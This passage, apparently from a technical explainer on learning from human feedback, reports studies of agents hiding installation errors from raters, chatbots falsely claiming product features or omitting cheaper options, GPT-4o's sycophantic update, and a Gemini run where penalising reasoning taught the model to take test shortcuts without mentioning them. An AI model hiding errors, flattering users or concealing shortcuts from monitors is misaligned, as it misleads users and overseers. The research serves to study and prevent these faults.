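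Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan the next steps. Spending the full hour on every detail would give the adviser a more accurate picture of the work but leave no time for planning.

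Their main theorem is that if training selects a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the selected policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof follows from the equation above. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be greater. That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but it assumes nothing about how the rater forms beliefs.

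### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. The agent has installed graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the graphics card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A success still appears in the log, but a failure does not, and a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5 because the user dislikes it more than a visible one.

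If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers (a return of 1) or hidden a failure (a return of −5). A rater who thinks these equally likely estimates the return at −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding it raises the rater's estimate by 2 but lowers the true return by 1.

The table gives the returns in two situations, calculated from the researchers' formulas. In the first, the installation succeeds 50% of the time, and when the log is silent, the rater believes there is a 50% chance that a failure was hidden. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the rater puts that chance at 90%.

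| What the agent does | True return, first situation | Apparent return, first situation | True return, second situation | Apparent return, second situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, training selects the attempt with hidden errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Training would select the attempt that doesn't hide errors only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. If the user disliked hidden failures more, this threshold would be lower, because the same suspicion would reduce the rating more.

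Suspicion causes a different fault, overjustification, in the second situation. The agent should stop, since CUDA will probably fail, but stopping leaves the silent log that the rater distrusts. Training instead selects the visible attempt, which will probably fail but shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. No level of suspicion would teach the agent to stop, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping when it fails and a better one when it succeeds.

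In the other example, the agent has installed Python, again worth 1, and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation has a 50% chance of success. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. The ordinary log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A longer log would show the success, but it would annoy the user and subtract 1.

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, trusting rater | Apparent return, sceptical rater |
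|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Tries NumPy, ordinary log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries NumPy, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The trusting rater, who puts the chance that a silent log means success at 90%, trains the agent to do nothing and get the credit. At 10%, the sceptical rater trains it to fill the log with unwanted proof of success. The learned behaviour switches at 30%. The agent doesn't learn the best action, the ordinary installation, at any level of trust, because stopping always looks better to the rater than risking a visible error.

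These examples show how the faults arise, but not how often. The researchers simulated the rater, chose the rewards and kept the rater's beliefs fixed, whereas a real user who discovered one hidden error would have less trust in the next log that showed none. If a rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average apparent return would equal the true one. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but it suggests an easy precaution, which is to tell raters that the agent can suppress its error messages and how often it has done so.

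### When modelling the rater's view is enough

If the developer knows what the rater saw and believed, the training method can search for a reward whose expected value under those beliefs reproduces the rater's choices. It may pick the wrong one if several different rewards would produce the same choices.

In the NumPy example, only one reward fits. The silent log mixes two possibilities, stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly. But the rater also judges events that leave an unmistakable log, and the return from stopping follows from those:

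stopping after Python = (Python, then a NumPy failure) − (a NumPy failure alone) + (doing nothing) = 0 − (−1) + 0 = 1

The sceptical rater values the silent log at 1.5 and believes there is a 10% chance that it came from a success. The success must therefore be worth (1.5 − 0.9 × 1) / 0.1 = 6, which is correct.

The reward in the CUDA example remains ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, and no other log gives separate information about the two cases. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each case is. If the rater considers them equally likely and each is really worth 11, a reward of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors visible would explain every choice just as well. An agent trained on that reward would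 hide its errors, even if the developer had modelled the rater perfectly and collected unlimited feedback.

Lang and colleagues give a general condition for feedback to determine the return, apart from a constant. There must be no nonzero change to the return that some reward on individual states could produce and that leaves all of the rater's expected values the same. When the rater sees everything, every nonzero change alters at least one of these expected values, so the problem doesn't arise in the standard theory.

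The researchers tested the corrected method in four simulated versions of the examples. Standard training led the agent to choose a worse action in all four, while the corrected method led it to choose the best action in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors because of the ambiguity. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck because that case was also ambiguous.

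They also prove that, without ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. However, nobody has a table of what a real rater believes about every sequence of events on a computer, and people don't form beliefs in such detail. It may be more practical to model what raters expect about a few features that matter, such as whether a program works. Until such models exist, showing raters more of what happened seems more useful than modelling their beliefs about it. A developer could run the installed package and show raters the result, or pay for full inspection of a random sample and combine it with cheaper partial judgments. Raters could also question the AI about what it did, although this helps only if its answers are truthful.

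### When the result lies in the future

A shopper can read a chatbot's advice and still not know whether the television it recommends will be any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in simulated shopping, restaurant recommendation and course advice. Each customer had one firm requirement and three options. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each option, with some features marked as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

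The researchers scored true utility from the customer's decision:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid

For example, if two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77. Buying a television without 8K scores −1 at any price.

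A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, produced the feedback by playing a customer who talked to two stores' chatbots, made a decision and picked the store with the better service. Liang and colleagues trained two smaller, now dated models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 such preferences for each kind of advice. Under immediate feedback, the customer picked a store right after the conversations. Under hindsight simulation, the customer first learned a simulated outcome, such as that the television they had bought did not have 8K after all.

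The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. Because no decision scores below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. They would have been better off buying nothing. In one transcript, a television's listing didn't give its resolution, but the chatbot told the customer that it had 8K and recommended it as the cheapest suitable option. The customer bought it and was pleased. Satisfaction also rose and utility fell for restaurant and course advice.

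Hindsight reversed the fall in utility in all three settings, but a score of 0.18 is still far from the 1 that honest, complete advice could earn whenever a suitable option exists. Part of the reason may be that customers learned only about the option they had bought. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, found that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. The chatbot gained by leaving out information that hindsight would never reveal, which is another case of deceptive inflation. When the researchers showed customers full information about all the options, the gap between satisfaction and utility narrowed.

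### What people said before and after

A language model gave the training feedback, and people might not be misled in the same way. Liang and colleagues therefore had 200 people shop with two chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with hindsight. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. They could then keep the item or return it.

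| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share regretting the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. A person's first rating correlated significantly with how well they did for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. This is good evidence that people fall for the same false claims as the simulated customers. However, it comes from ten scenarios with replies written in advance, and the participants were spending imaginary money to meet requirements the researchers had given them. Shoppers spending $1,000 of their own money might check a product's specifications first.

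A separate study compared the AI's feedback with people's. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two stores, and the majority chose the same store as the AI every time. Ten matches out of ten are not conclusive, because a rater that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about once in twenty attempts. The comparison also covers only choices between stores for simple purchases.

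### How far to trust a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues simulate outcomes because waiting for real ones is slow and letting people suffer the results of bad advice is unethical. They argue that this can work even with a mediocre simulator. A chatbot can exaggerate to make a customer predict a better outcome, but a simulator that never sees the conversation makes the same prediction about a purchase whatever the chatbot said.

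They tested this by using the chatbot's own model, the much weaker Llama-2-7B, as the simulator. With PPO, true utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. So the simulator's quality mattered far less than whether customers saw an outcome.

They also prove a result about how far ahead raters need to see. If raters see N steps of what follows, the outcomes beyond that point can change the difference in return between two options by at most

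γᴺ⁺¹ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards that range over 1 point, the limit is 9 when raters see no later steps, 1.1 when they see 20 and 0.05 when they see 50. But the formula counts only the outcomes that raters don't see, so it doesn't limit errors in the ones they do see.

Those errors can still mislead training. A chatbot can steer customers towards purchases that the simulator overrates, even though it can't change the simulator's predictions by persuasion. If the simulator overrated a brand, training would reward the chatbot for recommending it, and the chatbot could do so without saying anything false. The shopping task hardly tests this, because predicting the outcome mostly meant looking up whether a product had a feature. The results of medical, financial or career advice depend on causes that nobody fully understands, and a simulator built from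 a similar language model may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. Before relying on simulated outcomes in such fields, a developer should compare a sample of them with records of what happened to people who made the same choices.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A released assistant gets immediate feedback from enormous numbers of users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues people's approval, for instance by tailoring its answers to raters' quirks without improving the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

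The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes in this update, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

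Changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and user approval scores the flattering reply 3 points higher. If one change makes approval 10% of the total reward, the honest reply still leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so a test of that change alone would find nothing wrong. If three such changes bring approval to 30%, the flattering reply leads by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2.

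Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. One of these measures was also part of the reward, and all of them record what users like at the time. If users approve of a flattering answer in training, they will probably approve of it in a trial too, so the trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. The testers' doubts were valuable because the testers judged how the model ought to behave rather than what users liked. OpenAI has since said that it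 will test for sycophancy before releases and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the trial results are good.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues make the same diagnosis, and it fits cases such as encouragement to act on an impulse, which a user may regret a week later. It doesn't fit people who know they are being flattered and enjoy it, because hindsight would not change their rating. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. That seems too strict, because a thumbs-down often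 identifies a real failure, as OpenAI points out. Using complaints to find faults for experts to examine would keep most of that benefit without rewarding the model for approval.

Few experiments have yet isolated the effect of immediate feedback on sycophancy, and those are small. Liang and colleagues measured how often a model's answers shifted when the user's stated preferences changed. The figure was 68.5% for the original Llama-3-8B, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback about shopping and 66.7% after training with hindsight. The differences are in the expected direction, but they are slight and the researchers give no margin of error. Hindsight showed a clearer benefit in their tests of false statements, where average accuracy rose from 44% to 50%, while immediate feedback left it about the same, at 43%. Training with hindsight about shopping seems to have made the model somewhat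 more truthful on other subjects, but there is little sign that it reduced sycophancy.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a view of how the model reached its result. Developers can use this reasoning in training by penalising a model when it mentions a forbidden shortcut, such as special code that passes a test without solving the problem. But this penalty rewards the model for not mentioning the shortcut, whether or not the model still takes it.

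*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant to apply to a model's behaviour but also reached its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

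The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught about 89 of every 100 at the start and only 64 at the end. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

Google studied a small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in larger runs. It is fairly clear that the penalty caused the effect, though, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. Google uses the incident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who follow this rule can still read the reasoning to find shortcuts, then fix the test or reward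 that encouraged them.

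## Correcting for noisy and biased feedback when fitting the reward

A developer who suspects that some labels are wrong can improve the labels or change how the reward model learns from them. Improving the labels is usually the better first step because it requires fewer assumptions about what went wrong. Neither approach recovers information the raters never had, such as an error that didn't appear in the log.

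### Improving the labels

The simplest way to correct for noisy labels is to ask several raters about each pair and take the majority answer. Suppose everyone really prefers answer A to answer B, but raters pick B by mistake 20% of the time. The majority of three raters will be wrong 10% of the time, and the majority of five 6%. Asking two raters, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same result as always asking three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree, but it needs only 2.3 labels per pair on average. These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. If they share a bias, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so they will disagree on few of the wrongly labelled pairs.

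A majority vote also discards how close the vote was. A soft label keeps this information by recording the share of raters who preferred A. If q is that share and s is the reward gap in A's favour, the loss becomes

loss = −q · log σ(s) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(s))

If three of five raters prefer A, this loss is lowest at s = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. With a majority label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap s grows, so training treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. Storing the five votes as separate training examples has the same effect as a soft label.

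In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels on four datasets with several raters per pair, some of them AI models. Soft labels had mixed effects on accuracy. For a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, they raised accuracy on RewardBench from 77.7% to 79.4%. For one trained on MultiPref, they lowered it from 75.9% to 71.7%, but raised accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, from 57.1% to 59.3%. Soft labels more often reduced overconfidence. With the PersonalLLM dataset, they cut the average loss on PPE-P from 1.25 to 0.73, though a model that always predicted 50% would have scored 0.69.

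Removing careless raters early also helps. If 10% of the labels come from people who click at random, about half of those labels are wrong, which adds roughly 5 percentage points to the flip rate. Removing the raters who disagree most with the majority can exclude careful raters instead. On questions that divide raters, someone who clicks at random matches the majority half the time, while a careful rater who holds the minority view may match it only 10% of the time. Repeated pairs and questions with verified answers are safer tests, because a careful rater with an unusual view can pass both.

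### Choosing the question and the form of feedback

Extra feedback is most useful where the learned reward is still wrong, and the best form to ask for may depend on the situation. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Anand and Saisubramanian describe a method that chooses both where to ask for feedback and which form to request. One of their simulated robots has to cross a room quickly, and its original reward doesn't penalise breaking vases. The robot can ask a person to approve its actions, correct them, rank them or demonstrate a safe one.

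The method first groups similar situations, such as those with a vase on carpet or a vase on a hard floor. After each round, it compares the person's feedback with what the robot had predicted, and takes more of the next questions from the groups where the predictions were furthest off. It then picks the form of feedback with the highest score:

score = p / (V · C) + √(log t / n)

Here p is the probability that the person will respond in that form, C is the time or effort it takes them, and V is how far the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback after learning from it. The second term favours forms the person has rarely used, where t is the current round and n is the number of times the person has used that form.

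Suppose, using invented numbers, that corrections have p = 0.6, C = 3 and V = 0.1, while approvals have p = 0.9, C = 1 and V = 0.5. The first term is 2.0 for corrections and 1.8 for approvals. In round 10, if the person has given corrections six times and approvals three times, the second term adds 0.62 for corrections and 0.88 for approvals. The totals are then 2.62 for corrections and 2.68 for approvals, so the robot asks for an approval.

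In four simulated tasks, this method reduced harmful side effects about as well as the alternatives or better. The best order for combining forms of feedback differed between tasks, which supports choosing the form as learning proceeds. However, caution raised the robot's average cost of reaching the goal in the vase task to 63, compared with 54 for a robot that knew the true penalties.

Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is accurate whenever the person gives it, so their method makes better use of limited feedback but doesn't correct errors. With unreliable raters, it could waste questions, because it treats a mistaken answer as surprising and asks more about similar situations.

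### A loss that allows for flips

If better labels are too expensive, the developer can change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the ordinary DPO loss and assume that a known share ε of the labels are random flips:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss for the recorded label − ε · loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 74%. The loss is 0.30 for the recorded label and 1.35 for the reversed one, so the corrected loss is (0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 1.35) / 0.8 = 0.17. If the label had been flipped, the two losses would swap and the corrected loss would be (0.9 × 1.35 − 0.1 × 0.30) / 0.8 = 1.48. Since flips happen 10% of the time, the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 1.48 = 0.30, the same as the loss for the correct label. The same formula works for training a separate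 reward model.

The correction removes the distortion on average but makes training noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, matching the results from clean labels takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

They tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. Label smoothing, a common alternative, reached only 0.83. It adds a share of the reversed-label loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the model more cautious but doesn't undo the flips. On real dialogue preferences, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting point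 by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

In the film-review test, the researchers knew the flip rate because they had created the flips. The next table shows what happens when a developer guesses it, using the earlier example in which a 20% flip rate reduces a 90% preference for A to 74%.

| Guessed ε | Fitted preference for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 74% | 1.05 |
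| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | none | grows without limit |

If the guess for ε is too low, part of the distortion remains. Guessing too high can cause a much worse problem. Only 26% of the labels favour B, so a guess above 26% implies more flips than there are labels for B, and the model can keep lowering the loss without limit by widening the gap between A and B. The same can happen at the correct ε if each pair has only one label and the model is flexible enough to memorise individual pairs. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, a developer needs a similar constraint, such as stopping training early.

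Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. It can also be estimated from how often raters make mistakes on pairs where the right choice is obvious, and it is safer to round this estimate down. Raters' consistency on repeated pairs is a poor guide to ε, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for people wavering between answers of similar quality.

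The correction slightly worsens any bias that raters share. If a preference for long answers means that only 38% of raters choose the short, correct one, assuming that 10% of labels are flipped lowers the fitted preference for it to 35%.

### When some labels are less reliable than others

When raters judge some qualities less reliably than others, correcting with a single flip rate can make the resulting imbalance worse. Suppose raters prefer clear explanations 80% of the time and working code 80% of the time, but flip 10% of labels about clarity and 30% of labels about code. Both reward gaps should be 1.39. Without a correction, the fitted gaps are 1.05 for clarity and 0.49 for code. Correcting with the average flip rate of 20% gives 2.20 and 0.85, so clarity gets 2.6 times the weight of working code, up from 2.1 without the correction.

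*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) classifies each label as correct, reversed or effectively a tie. It takes the gap between the rewards that the policy in training implies for the preferred and rejected responses, and compares it with the gaps for other recent pairs. If the gap is well above average, training reinforces the label. If it is well below average, training mostly uses the reversed label, and if it is near average, training gives more weight to treating the pair as a tie. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the gaps are unreliable early on.

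Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the method's answers beat ordinary DPO's 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The method separated flipped labels from correct ones only moderately well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, it gave a flipped label a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. The method also relies on the policy being right more often than the labels it contradicts. If the policy has already learned to prefer long answers, the method may wrongly treat labels that favour short ones as flipped.

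Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates for public datasets appeared earlier, compare each label with the labels on similar answers. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. One set contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the answers with the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between two items is larger if the answers differ in meaning or the label differs from the prediction.

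Suppose five similar answers all have a predicted score of 0.8, and raters marked four of them good (1) and one bad (0). The squared error is 0.04 for each good label and 0.64 for the bad one. Standard optimal transport must match all five labels, but SelectiveRM matches only a set share, such as 80%. At that share, the bad label stays unmatched and has no effect on the next update.

The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and measured each reward model's squared error on labels they had left alone:

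| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

The gain over ordinary training is substantial, but the lead over the best competitor is small. Most of the gain came from leaving out costly labels, since a version that ignored meaning scored 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Policies trained on the rewards also improved modestly. For example, one model's HarmBench safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

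SelectiveRM still requires an estimate of the overall error rate, because it works best when the share of labels it matches is close to the share that are correct. It also assumes that correct labels are more consistent across similar answers than wrong ones. This assumption fails when raters share a bias. If they nearly always mark long answers as good, a rare label that correctly marks a long answer as bad will look like a mistake.

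### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

Labels can also conflict because people really differ about an answer. As in the earlier example of two opposed groups, Bradley–Terry reduces such a division to a small reward gap. Fang and colleagues instead predict two numbers for each answer, an average reward r and a standard deviation s for how much its value varies. The probability of preferring A to B is then

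P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Comparisons alone can't settle these numbers. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons wouldn't show how much people disagree in absolute terms.

Using two anchors solves this problem. An anchor is a fixed quality threshold, and each judgment labels whether an answer passes it. Suppose "acceptable" is set at 0 and "good" at 1. If 84% of judgments call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its average quality is 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so the second answer is more divisive.

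Reward models built on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors reached 80–84% accuracy on RewardBench, depending on the source of the anchor labels. Bradley–Terry with soft labels reached 79.4%, and a model that predicted a variance without anchors reached 78.7%. On PPE-P, the anchored models scored 61–63%, compared with 60.9% for Bradley–Terry. With MultiPref as the training data, anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% to 78–82%, but at least two of the three anchored versions did worse than Bradley–Terry on PPE-P.

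These results don't show how much of the gain came from modelling disagreement. AI models supplied the anchor labels, and none of the competing methods had access to them, so the anchored models may have gained from the AI models' knowledge of good answers instead. Because the labels didn't come from people, the predicted variance may also not accurately measure disagreement between people. A developer who wants to measure that should collect at least some anchor labels from people. During policy training, the variance can also justify caution about disputed answers.

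### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Many developers have a few trusted human labels and a huge number of cheap AI ones. If the AI also labels the pairs that people have judged, the developer can measure its bias by comparing the two sets of labels, then subtract that bias when fitting the reward. This makes use of the AI labels without letting their biases dominate, as they would if the developer simply mixed them with the human ones.

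Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 55% of a small sample, and the AI prefers it in 65% of the same sample and in 68% of a much larger set. The AI favours length by 10 percentage points more than people do, so a corrected estimate for the large set is 68 − 10 = 58%. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses this idea to remove the AI's bias on average. However, the 10 points come from a small sample and may be far from the true difference.

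Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same idea to each training step and let the strength of the correction vary. They compute the update (the gradient) in three ways and combine them:

update = AI on small set + a · (human − AI on small set) + b · (AI on large set − AI on small set)

With a and b both set to 1, this is the full correction from the example. A smaller a accepts some of the AI's bias in return for less noise. When the set of AI labels is very large, the best value is

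a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the AI's bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the variation in the human-based updates that the AI labels can't predict. If B is 0.1 and S is 1, then a is 0.5 with 100 human labels and 0.91 with 1,000. The method therefore relies more on people when the AI is more biased or when there are more human labels. Because B and S are unknown, it adjusts a and b during training.

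Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models trained with 5% of labels from humans and the rest from AI models of varying quality. The table shows how accurately the reward models predict unseen human preferences.

| AI labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels mixed | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
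| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The "full correction" column is for an earlier method that sets a to 1 and adjusts only b. ABC-Align did best in every row. In the last row, the labeller was an untrained model that agreed with people no more often than chance, yet using its labels raised accuracy by 5 points. Those labels should contain almost no information about preferences, so some of the improvement probably has another cause, such as steadier training or luck.

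In a test with DPO, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with 5% trusted labels, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% even with 30% trusted labels. But the researchers simulated the AI labels with random flips, and the trusted labels came from UltraFeedback, whose labels Pan and colleagues list as AI-made. The test therefore shows that the method can use cheap labels efficiently, but not whether it can correct systematic differences between AI labels and human judgment.

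The human labels must come from a random sample of the same pairs that the AI labels. If people judge only the disputed pairs, the correction will reflect the AI's bias on those pairs and may be wrong for the rest. A developer who sends hard cases to people should therefore also have them label a separate random sample. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any bias the human raters share remains in the reward.

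### Whether disagreement is noise

Many of these corrections treat a label that conflicts with the others as a probable mistake. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and describes human preferences as inherently noisy, with uncertainty that more data is unlikely to resolve. But people with minority views also give labels that conflict with the majority's, so a method that removes noise may remove their views too.

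The robust DPO formula can erase a minority's preference if a developer mistakes disagreement for label noise. In the earlier example, 60% of raters choose A nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose B nine times out of ten, so A wins 58% of the comparisons. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 40% will get a corrected preference of (0.58 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 90% for A, which is exactly the majority's preference. The same calculation would be correct if the 40% really were flips. A developer can't tell the two cases apart using anonymous labels, one per pair, but can using repeated judgments from the same people.

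Raters can be consistent and still get facts wrong, as with Zuma's presidency. In such cases, the developer should check the facts and overrule the raters. When raters disagree about tone, risk or politics, there may be no correct answer to recover.

Soft labels and variance-aware models record that people disagree, but not who holds which view. Learning a separate reward for each group can preserve that information. Fang and colleagues describe work that does this using demographic data, group membership or information about individual users. This approach suits questions where each person can get a different answer, such as how formal a reply should be. However, it needs enough labels from each group, and people within a demographic group may still disagree. It also doesn't settle what to do when everyone must get the same answer, as with a public content policy.

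In that case, the developer needs an explicit rule for combining the groups' rewards, and the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose there is also a compromise answer, C, and the groups' rewards are as follows:

| Answer | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Weighted average | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.2 |

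Maximising the average reward selects A, while maximising the worse-off group's reward selects C. Writing the rule down at least lets people see and challenge this choice, which would go unnoticed if it were made through a flip rate of 40%.

Comparisons alone also don't provide enough information for either rule. Bradley–Terry fixes only differences in reward, so adding 3 to all of the minority's rewards would fit the data equally well. The worse-off group's reward would then be highest under A, and the second rule would switch from C to A. The average would still favour A, but if one group's raters are more careless, their fitted rewards shrink and their views count for less. Asking each group which answers are acceptable, as with the anchors, would provide a common reference point if the groups mean the same thing by "acceptable".

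## Optimising against an imperfect reward and noticing when it fails

Even after careful labelling and correction, a learned reward will be inaccurate for some outputs. The harm from these errors depends on how hard the developer optimises against the reward.

### How one rare error takes over

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy can answer a request in three ways:

| Answer | Starting probability | True utility | Learned reward |
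|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| Useless | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 0.01 | −1 | 3 |

The reward model scores the good and useless answers correctly. Its one mistake is on the harmful answer, which is so rare that raters may never have seen it. We find the trained policy by multiplying each starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescaling, as in the exact solution given earlier. With λ = 1, the products are 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90 for the good answer, 0.29 × 1 = 0.29 for the useless one and 0.01 × 20.1 = 0.20 for the harmful one. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.39, gives the second row below.

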